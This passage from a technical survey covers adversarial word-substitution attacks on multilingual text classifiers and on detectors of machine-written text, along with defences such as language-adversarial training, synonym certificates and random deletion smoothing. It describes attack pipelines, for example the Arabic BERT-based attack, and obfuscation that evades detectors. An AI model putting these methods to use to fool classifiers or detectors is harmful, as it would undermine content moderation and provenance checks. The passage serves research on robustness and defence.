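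The attacks did more harm to the English-only models on every measure. The intent results matter most here because intent recognition is text classification. Even the English-only models kept most of their intent accuracy, far more than models kept in Tan and Joty's tests. A request to find a flight often contains several words that identify the intent, whereas a single word can reverse the relation between two sentences in XNLI.

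The word-level attack ignores context, so some of its translations must be wrong. Part of the difference between the two attacks may therefore come from mistranslation rather than weakness in the model.

Birshert and Artemova also tried a defence that uses no labels from the other languages. For each of the six languages, they replaced about half the words of the English training sentences with translations, which gave 29,304 mixed sentences. They then trained the encoder to fill in hidden words in these sentences, as in its original pretraining, before fine-tuning it on the labelled requests.

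For models with English labels only, the defence nearly doubled the share of attacked requests they got entirely right. That share was about 5% under one attack and 10% under the other, so most attacks still succeeded. Under attack, intent accuracy rose somewhat with the European languages and fell slightly with Japanese and Chinese. Clean accuracy showed the same pattern.

This defence is more practical for a developer without labelled data in other languages, although it still needs translations of the training sentences. The losses in Japanese and Chinese contrast with the effect of English synonym augmentation, which raised clean accuracy most in languages distant from English. Replacing words one at a time in an English sentence may teach the encoder little about languages with a very different word order.

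### Language-adversarial training

Mixing languages in training should make it harder to tell from the classifier's internal vectors which language a sentence is in. Tan and Joty checked this by plotting the vectors in two dimensions. After English-only training, the Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed separate clusters, and after CAT the clusters were much less distinct.

Language-adversarial training pursues the same goal directly. It adds a second model, the discriminator, which receives the encoder's vector for a sentence and tries to name the language. The discriminator learns to minimise its own error, *L*(language), while the encoder and the classifier minimise

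*L*(label) − *λ* *L*(language).

The minus sign means the encoder is trained to increase the discriminator's error, and *λ* sets the weight of this term. Computing *L*(label) requires labelled text, which can be English only. *L*(language) requires only text whose language is known, such as unlabelled French. In practice, training reverses the sign of the language loss gradient as it passes from the discriminator back to the encoder. A single update then makes the discriminator better at identifying the language and changes the encoder's output so that the language is harder to identify.

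The "adversary" here is the discriminator. It never alters the text, and the objective doesn't require the answer to stay the same when someone swaps a word.

An invented example shows the difference. Let the encoder represent a review by two numbers. The first measures how positive the review is, and the second is +1 for English and −1 for French. Training on English alone gives no reason to ignore the second number, because it never varies. Suppose the classifier ends up with

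score = first number + 0.5 × second number.

A mildly positive review with a first number of 0.3 then scores 0.8 in English and −0.2 in French, so the classifier mislabels the French one. Language-adversarial training pushes the second number towards the same value in both languages. If it reaches 0 for both, the discriminator does no better than chance, and its loss settles at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Both reviews then score 0.3, and the classifier's accuracy carries over to French.

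Language-adversarial training does not itself make a classifier resistant to attack. A French synonym that lowers the first number by 0.4 still flips the label. In principle, though, language-adversarial training could help resistance carry over if the developer also uses adversarial training on English text, because the French review now has the same representation as the English one and so shares its robust region.

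A known weakness of the method is that the discriminator compares whole collections of sentences, not individual translations. Suppose the encoder placed positive French reviews where the negative English ones are, and vice versa. If both languages had equal numbers of each, the discriminator would still do no better than chance, but the classifier would get every French review wrong. The language loss itself doesn't penalize this error, though the pretrained encoder usually prevents it by placing translations near each other to begin with.

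Tan and Joty's comparison included a 2016 version of this method, the domain adversarial neural network (DANN). Its clean accuracy on XNLI was 51.9%, compared with 74.1% for English-only training, and on pairs in two different languages it was 35.1%, close to the 33% of random guessing. Under the Filipino attack, its accuracy was 12.1%, compared with 37.0% for the English-only classifier. Relative to average clean accuracy, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time against DANN and 50% against the English-only classifier, so DANN made the classifier easier to fool.

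DANN scored 6.5% under a new attack with the same 14 languages. It had seemed robust on the old adversarial sentences, where it scored 33.5% and the English-only classifier scored 3.5%. On those sentences it also beat training on full translations.

This is weak evidence against language-adversarial training in general. Such a large loss of clean accuracy suggests that this run went wrong, perhaps because the language loss had too much weight. A heavily weighted language loss can remove information that the task needs along with the language information.

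### Combining the two in a detector

*Learning from Dictionary* (Li, Zhou and Xie, 2026) combines training on attacked text with a loss of this kind in TASTE, a method for training a detector of machine-written text. The attacker inserts dictionary translations of words into the text, much as PolyGloss does, and the detector learns to classify the altered text correctly. The attacker and detector update at the same time, as in GREATER, the earlier detector by Li and colleagues.

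An additional term, the Language-Agnostic Adversarial Loss, encourages the detector to compute features that do not depend on the language. Li, Zhou and Xie expect it to help with both clean text in languages that have no training data and unfamiliar attacks.

Combining dictionary swaps with the language loss makes sense because the swaps tie individual words to their translations, which the language loss alone fails to do. The language loss, in turn, may extend the benefit to languages that have no dictionary.

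Across nine languages and eight kinds of attack, TASTE outperformed eight other detectors of machine-written text. The average F1 score rose by 0.064. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. The average attack success rate fell by 3.8% (apparently percentage points).

These are the most relevant recent results because they involve both unseen languages and attacks, but the averages don't show how much resistance carries over to unseen languages. They measure TASTE's lead over other detectors, rather than the effect of the training on its own base model. They also combine all nine languages. If the detector trained on dictionary words from a language, it had some practice in that language even without labelled documents. The same average could come from a large gain in such languages and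 no gain in the others.

TASTE's reduction of 3.8 points is much smaller than the roughly 14 points by which CAT lowered the success rate of the Filipino attack. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because CAT's baseline had no defence, while TASTE's competitors include strong detectors.

Unlike English synonym swaps, TASTE's dictionary swaps train the detector on shifts between languages. A French synonym attack on a French text makes a smaller shift, in a region where the classifier may have had no training, so success against either kind of shift doesn't imply success against the other.

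### Detectors in eleven languages

Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of attacks across languages in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*. They tested 37 detectors of machine-written text on news texts in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Czech and Ukrainian, after altering the texts with ten automatic methods. They used about 8,000 texts written by people and 66,000 written by eight language models. All ten methods caused some detectors to miss machine-written text in every language, and the most effective method succeeded up to 70% of the time in some languages.

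Five multilingual models were fine-tuned on English, Spanish or Russian texts alone, and also on all the training languages together. None of these detectors was trained on altered texts. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing would give 0.5. The test covers all 11 languages, and most of its machine-written texts have been altered.

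| Base model | All training languages | Russian only | Spanish only | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| mDeBERTa | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.862 | 0.611 |
| mBERT | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.851 | 0.720 |
| mGPT | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.618 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.582 |

English was the worst single training language for all five models. Distance from the test languages doesn't obviously explain this, since they include Dutch and German, which are closely related to English. Researchers have done nearly all synonym hardening on English. A method that carries over well from English might do better from Russian or Spanish, and a failure from English would not show that resistance can't carry over.

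However, these figures do not show whether a detector scores poorly because it misjudges Ukrainian text in general or because the alterations fool it. They also do not depend on the threshold a detector uses to separate "human" from "machine" text. The best detector in the table ranked texts well, but at its own threshold its F1 averaged over the two labels was only 0.57. In a new language, the threshold may be so far off that a detector flags almost everything as machine-written. Its attack success rate would then be close to zero, since this rate counts only machine-written texts that change from detected to undetected.

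Macko and colleagues also retrained detectors with altered texts added to the training data, and they report that even this simple augmentation improved robustness in most cases. This makes it likely that augmentation works for multilingual detectors in general, which the English studies couldn't establish. It doesn't by itself show that the protection extends to languages with no altered texts in the training data.

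Such a detector could also do well without becoming robust in the sense that matters here. Macko and colleagues left altered human texts out of their experiments, because it is unclear whether a human text modified by a machine still counts as human. All the altered texts in the test were therefore machine-written, so a detector could improve its score by learning to recognise traces of the alteration. It would then catch disguised machine text, but it would also flag human texts that had been through a translation or paraphrasing tool. Synonym augmentation for film reviews does not have this problem, because it alters positive and negative reviews alike.

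The test provides little evidence about synonym attacks outside English. One of the ten methods replaces words with synonyms, but it uses an English dictionary. Eight of the ten methods were usable in several languages.

An English-trained detector's results are also a poor guide to its performance on clean text in other languages. Macko and Kopal (2025) describe existing detectors as almost unusable outside English, because most research concentrates on English and the detectors rely on transfer alone. A detector hardened against synonym attacks would have the same problem, and a lower attack success rate would have little practical value in a language where it misclassifies most ordinary texts.

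## How good are the synonym lists, and what if a language has none?

Most of the words that published attacks swap into English texts are not true synonyms, and readers usually say the swaps change the meaning. In many other languages, a defender would first have to build a synonym list. Defenses that randomly mask or delete words need no list, but their main published tests use only English text.

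### How many of the swapped words are synonyms

WordNet sorts a word's synonyms by sense. For "recommend", it lists "commend" under the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for something. The PWWS attack ignores these senses, so it may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news articles that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Of the 26,600 swapped words, 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% were synonyms in some other sense. About 4% were other forms of the original word, such as a verb in a different tense.

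By this standard, lists built from word vectors contain even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and generated 30 candidates for each word in three ways. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Forms of the same word | Antonyms | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
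| Counter-fitted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

WordNet is a strict standard, since a word it doesn't list as a synonym can still fit the sentence and keep its meaning. Chiang and Lee didn't ask readers to judge the words in the last column. They also used a program to pick the sense of each original word, and its mistakes would put some good synonyms in the wrong column.

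Human ratings of the attacks are somewhat better but still poor. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether changes to a text preserved its meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues' population-based attack averaged 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. In one review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

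Judges' ratings of altered sentences depend on how the question is worded. Jin and colleagues asked two judges per task whether an altered sentence was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues object that readers may call two texts similar simply because they differ in a few words.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers short fragments with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated 100 swaps from each of four attacks, using a scale from 1 to 7 for how strongly they agreed that the meaning was preserved. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

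An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is. They estimate

share of valid attacks = sum over *i* of (share of attacks that change *i* words) × (share of valid swaps)^*i*.

If 24% of word swaps are valid, a one-word attack is valid 24% of the time, a two-word attack 6% and a three-word attack 1.4%. Averaged over the lengths of real attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these averages.

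The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers should be less tolerant of several changes at once. But valid swaps probably cluster, because some texts consist of words with many close synonyms. In the extreme case where 24% of texts allowed only valid swaps and the rest allowed none, 24% of three-word attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. The true figure for TextFooler could be well above 4%, though still a minority.

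The attacks include filters that should remove bad candidates, but Chiang and Lee found that these work poorly:

- **Word similarity.** They measured how well a similarity threshold separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.63 against synonyms in another sense and 0.43 against forms of the same word. A stricter threshold therefore tends to keep "films" as a replacement for "film" and to discard real synonyms.
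- **Sentence similarity.** Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as little as replacing them with synonyms.
- **Grammar checking.** They put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form in 1,039 correct sentences. The checker reported 0.97 errors per sentence.

### What bad synonyms do to attack results and certificates

Published attack success rates overstate how often an attacker could fool a classifier without changing the meaning. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser and colleagues used a loose filter, requiring a word similarity of only 0.5, and success rates on news articles still fell from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS and from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack.

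But even under the strict rules, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify the review as positive. Hauser and colleagues point out that the high thresholds also exclude many swaps that readers accept, so the strict success rate may understate what a careful attacker could do.

A swap can also change the meaning without changing the correct label. If "striker" becomes "hitter" in a football report, the text is still about sport, and a classifier that labels it business is wrong. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines a valid example as one to which readers give the original label. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues did well by that standard, since 92.3% of volunteers' labels matched the original, but its swaps scored only 2.70 out of 5 for meaning. Both results are plausible for film reviews, where a few odd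 words rarely hide the reviewer's opinion. Bad synonyms do more damage in tasks like XNLI, where one word can reverse the correct label.

Bad synonyms affect defences as well. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered a classifier's accuracy, while training on examples from the stricter attack did not. Hauser and colleagues combined synonym augmentation with a vote over eight copies of each text, with 40% of the words randomly swapped. TextFooler's success rate on news articles fell from 85.0% to 52.4% with augmentation alone and to 3.9% with the vote added, while clean accuracy dropped by less than a point. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than attack papers suggest. However, they describe the vote as reverting attacks, which suggests they applied it to texts the attack had already found and did not let the attack search against the vote. Their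 defence also chose replacements using the same similarity threshold as the attack.

A certificate remains mathematically correct whatever is on the list, and it covers any real synonyms there. But wrong entries make certified accuracy harder to interpret. If the list wrongly includes "superb" as a synonym for "terrible", a classifier passes the test only if it gives the same answer after that swap, even when the correct answer has changed.

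The figure of one synonym in 30 probably doesn't apply to SAFER's lists, because they require a similarity of at least 0.8 and Hauser and colleagues found that readers accept more similar words more often. But the stricter lists also leave out more of the words an attacker may use. Both critical studies ran TextFooler with a minimum similarity of 0.5, not the 0.7 given in the original paper, so the gap between SAFER's lists and the attack as commonly run is wider than the published descriptions imply.

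### What a certificate would need in a second language

SAFER's theorem doesn't refer to English. With French synonym lists, a defender could certify a classifier's answers on French text without French labels, because the test uses only the votes and the lists. The defender would need labels only to measure how many certified answers are correct.

Ye and colleagues assume that synonym lists are symmetric, so that if "awful" is listed as a synonym of "terrible", "terrible" is also listed as a synonym of "awful". Building the lists with a similarity threshold guarantees this, but taking each word's eight nearest neighbours doesn't, because a rare word's nearest neighbour may be a common word with many closer neighbours of its own. The defender can fix this by adding the missing reverse entries.

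The theorem also requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of equal size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word has a set of 50 words, all of which also belong to its synonym's set of 100. The overlap formula divides the 50 shared words by the 50 in the first set and gives 1, which would mean that swapping the word for its synonym can't affect the vote. But after the swap, half of the random copies contain a word that could not appear before. If the classifier labels all of these copies differently, the vote moves by 50 percentage points and the certificate is false.

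SAFER follows chains of synonyms, so a word and its synonym always belong to the same connected group and have perturbation sets of equal size. If the synonym relation isn't symmetric, a chain may lead from one word to the other but not back, and the sizes can differ.

Finally, the classifier has to stay accurate on the randomly altered French copies. A multilingual encoder fine-tuned on English synonyms has not been fine-tuned on French ones, and any loss of accuracy narrows the lead in the vote. In the earlier example, an English review with votes of 95% to 5% passed with five replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.9. If the votes on a French review were 85% to 15%, the lead would be 0.70, and the test would pass with four such words (2*q*_X = 0.69) but fail with five (0.82).

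An English certificate can't substitute for a French one. Take "The service was terrible" and its translation "Le service était terrible". The words "service" and "terrible" have the same spelling in both languages, so their perturbation sets are identical and their overlap is 1. But "the" and "le" share no replacements, and neither do "was" and "était", so their overlap is 0. The share of random copies that the two sentences have in common is the product of the four overlaps:

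0 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

So *q*_X = 1, and the test would require a lead of more than 2, but the largest possible lead is 1. The English votes therefore put no limit on the French votes. If the translation had a different number of words, the comparison by position would be undefined.

A defender could add translations to the lists, so that "était" becomes a listed replacement for "was". The certificate would then cover word-for-word translations and mixtures of the two languages. But the classifier would have to vote correctly on copies that mix English and French at random, and translations with a different word order would still not be covered.

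### Inflection, agreement and word boundaries

A usable list needs each synonym in the right grammatical form. Chiang and Lee found that, even in English, counter-fitted vectors returned about seven times as many other forms of the same word as synonyms with the right sense. Languages with many case or verb endings have more such forms, so word vectors would probably return lists made up mostly of them.

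Because of grammatical agreement, replacing one word can require changing others. In French, "une belle voiture" (a beautiful car) becomes "un beau véhicule" when "véhicule" replaces "voiture", because the new noun is masculine. SAFER draws each word independently, so if each position offered one masculine and one feminine word, only two of the eight possible combinations would agree. The certificate would still be valid, provided the lists contained all the forms, but the classifier would have to label many ungrammatical copies correctly.

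Chinese, Japanese and Thai normally have no spaces between words, so a program must first split the text. The Chinese string 研究生命 can be read as 研究 + 生命 ("to study life") or as 研究生 + 命 ("graduate student" + "fate"). Swapping a word next to such a string can change how the program splits it. The attacked sentence may then have different words at positions the attacker never touched, which makes the theorem's comparison of the two sentences invalid. The defender would need to split the text in a way that doesn't depend on neighbouring words, such as into single characters, but synonym lists for characters make little sense.

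### A synonym attack in Arabic

An attacker doesn't need a synonym list, because a language model can propose replacements. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, present what they describe as the first study of word-level attacks in Arabic. They attacked classifiers for hotel reviews, written mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, and for social media posts, written mostly in dialect. The strongest classifiers were fine-tuned versions of AraBERT, a BERT model for Arabic. The attack worked as follows:

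1. It ranked the words of a text by deleting them one at a time, as TextFooler does.
2. A second AraBERT model proposed 50 replacements for each important word.
3. A part-of-speech tagger and a multilingual sentence encoder, with a minimum similarity of 0.80, filtered the proposals.
4. The attack kept a replacement if it changed the classifier's answer.

The results for the AraBERT classifiers, on 1,000 texts from each dataset, are as follows.

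| Measure | Hotel reviews | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (%) | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| After the attack (%) | 73.9 | 63.6 |
| After adversarial training, new attack (%) | 76.5 | 65.7 |
| Share of the loss restored | 18% | 8% |

Alshahrani and colleagues call these figures accuracies but calculate them by averaging the classifier's prediction scores, so the figures can't be compared with the accuracies in English studies. On the hotel reviews, another classifier had an "accuracy" of 32% by this measure before any attack, although it labelled 75% of the test set correctly. The attack found adversarial examples for 51% of the hotel reviews and 26% of the posts.

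The defence retrained the classifier with the successful adversarial examples added to its training data. Alzantot and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2018, which also failed to make a classifier much more resistant. Methods that generate new attacks during training worked better in English and might do so in Arabic, but the study didn't test them.

Four native speakers rated the altered hotel reviews highly. For AraBERT, the scores were 98% for grammar relative to the originals and 88.5% for similar meaning. The published examples are less convincing. In one, the attack changed "good" to "excellent" and the label changed from "Good" to "Excellent", which are two of the four possible labels. In another, "May God have mercy on Nadine" became "May God protect Nadine", which no longer suggests that she has died, and the label changed from negative to positive. The classifier was arguably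 right both times. In a third example, replacing "exceptional" with "excellent" lowered the label from "Excellent" to "Good", which looks like a real mistake.

This is unsurprising, since BERT's candidates also included the fewest true synonyms in English. Arabic adjectives must agree with their nouns in definiteness, number and gender, which a part-of-speech check can't guarantee. The study trained its classifiers on labelled Arabic, so it doesn't show whether resistance learned in English carries over.

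### Random masking and random deletion

The simplest way to smooth a classifier without synonyms is to hide words. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, replaces a large share of the words in each copy of a text with a blank marker, then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for the copies. If an attacker has changed a few words, any copy that hides all of them is the same as a copy of the original. Masking doesn't change the number of words, so RanMASK covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

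Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, instead delete each word independently with probability *p*. Suppose that an attacker substitutes *r* words. The random deletion removes all of them with probability *p*^*r*, and the remaining text is then equally likely to come from the original or the attacked version. Only the other copies can vote differently, at most a share 1 − *p*^*r*. As with SAFER, the lead can shrink by at most twice that share, so the answer is safe for any

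*r* ≤ log((2 − lead) / 2) / log *p*, rounded down.

The same limit holds for any mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions, though the proof needs extra steps because the two texts can differ in length. The inserted or substituted words can be anything, including misspellings, antonyms or words from another language.

With *p* = 0.9 and votes of 95% to 5%, the lead is 0.9 and the limit is 5.67, so the certificate covers five edits. A unanimous vote would cover six. Raising *p* to 0.95 increases the maximum to 13, but the classifier must then classify the text from one word in twenty.

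The two methods were compared on five English datasets, with RoBERTa as the classifier. Each answer used 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate, with an accepted error of 5%. The table shows the best setting for each dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | Undefended accuracy (%) | RanMASK accuracy (%) | CERT-ED accuracy (%) | Median certified changes, RanMASK / CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
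| AG News (topics) | 38 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 2 / 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 2 / 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 6 / 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 6 / 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 7 / 8 |

For a typical IMDB review of 231 words, the certificates cover only two edits, while TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in the original experiments, or roughly 14 in a review of that length. SAFER's certificate covers changes to every word, but only replacements from the synonym lists.

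Against actual attacks, deletion did better than its certificates imply. TextFooler cut the undefended classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 94.8% to 8.0% and CERT-ED's from 87.9% to 54.0%, succeeding against 92% and 39% of the correctly classified reviews. RanMASK's accuracy under attack was 53.0%. The attack had access to the smoothed classifier's confidence, so it could search for changes that shifted the vote. But each attack had only ten minutes, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues counted timeouts as failed attacks. This may overstate the robustness of a defence that needs 100 runs of the classifier for every attempted change.

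Deletion doesn't solve the problem of edits that change a text's meaning. Inserting "not" into a review is a single edit, and a certificate for one edit guarantees that the predicted label stays the same. Such a guarantee suits spam detection, where much of the message carries evidence, better than short opinions, where one word may decide the label. Deletion also lowered accuracy more on IMDB than on any other dataset in the comparison.

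A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths badly. At 90%, a text of 20 words keeps about two, and a text of 1,000 words keeps about 100, more than the classifier may need. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the number of words *n*:

rate = max(*p*_min, 1 − *k*/*n*).

On IMDB, *p*_min is 0.9 and *k* is 23. A review of average length then loses 90% of its words, while a review of 1,000 words loses 97.7% and keeps about 23. Insertions and deletions change the text's length *n*, so an attacker can also change the deletion rate. For each radius, the method therefore computes the worst-case vote for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, using the resulting length. AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and tunes the number of words kept for each group on the training data.

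| Dataset | Mean certified edits, CERT-ED at 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five labels) | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that a certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts. Each further edit multiplies that number by about ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude is only four or five more edits. The largest gains also come partly from deleting more words. At a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED can never certify more than six edits, while AdaptDel+ may use a higher rate. On SpamAssassin, the simpler AdaptDel reached 11.58 edits with a minimum rate of 95% and almost no loss of accuracy. A fair test would compare AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at a higher fixed rate.

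The five-label Yelp reviews remain difficult, as the Amazon ratings were for SAFER. Accuracy fell from 69.3% without smoothing to between 56% and 59% with deletion smoothing. AdaptDel did about as well as CERT-ED against real attacks, so its advantage is in the certificates.

Neither deletion paper reports a test outside English. Deletion should be easier than SAFER to move to another language, because it needs only a rule for dividing the text. Both papers split text at spaces, which would turn a whole Chinese sentence into one or two "words". The theorem also works with single characters, but replacing a two-character word would then count as two edits.

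For a language without labels, a developer could fine-tune a multilingual encoder on English texts with most of their words deleted, then use it to classify shortened copies of a French text and take the majority vote. The French certificate would need no synonyms and no French training labels. If the votes on a French review split 80% to 20% at a 90% deletion rate, no three edits could change the predicted label, compared with five for the English review at 95% to 5%. It is untested whether a classifier trained on English fragments can still recognise the right label from a tenth of the words in French.
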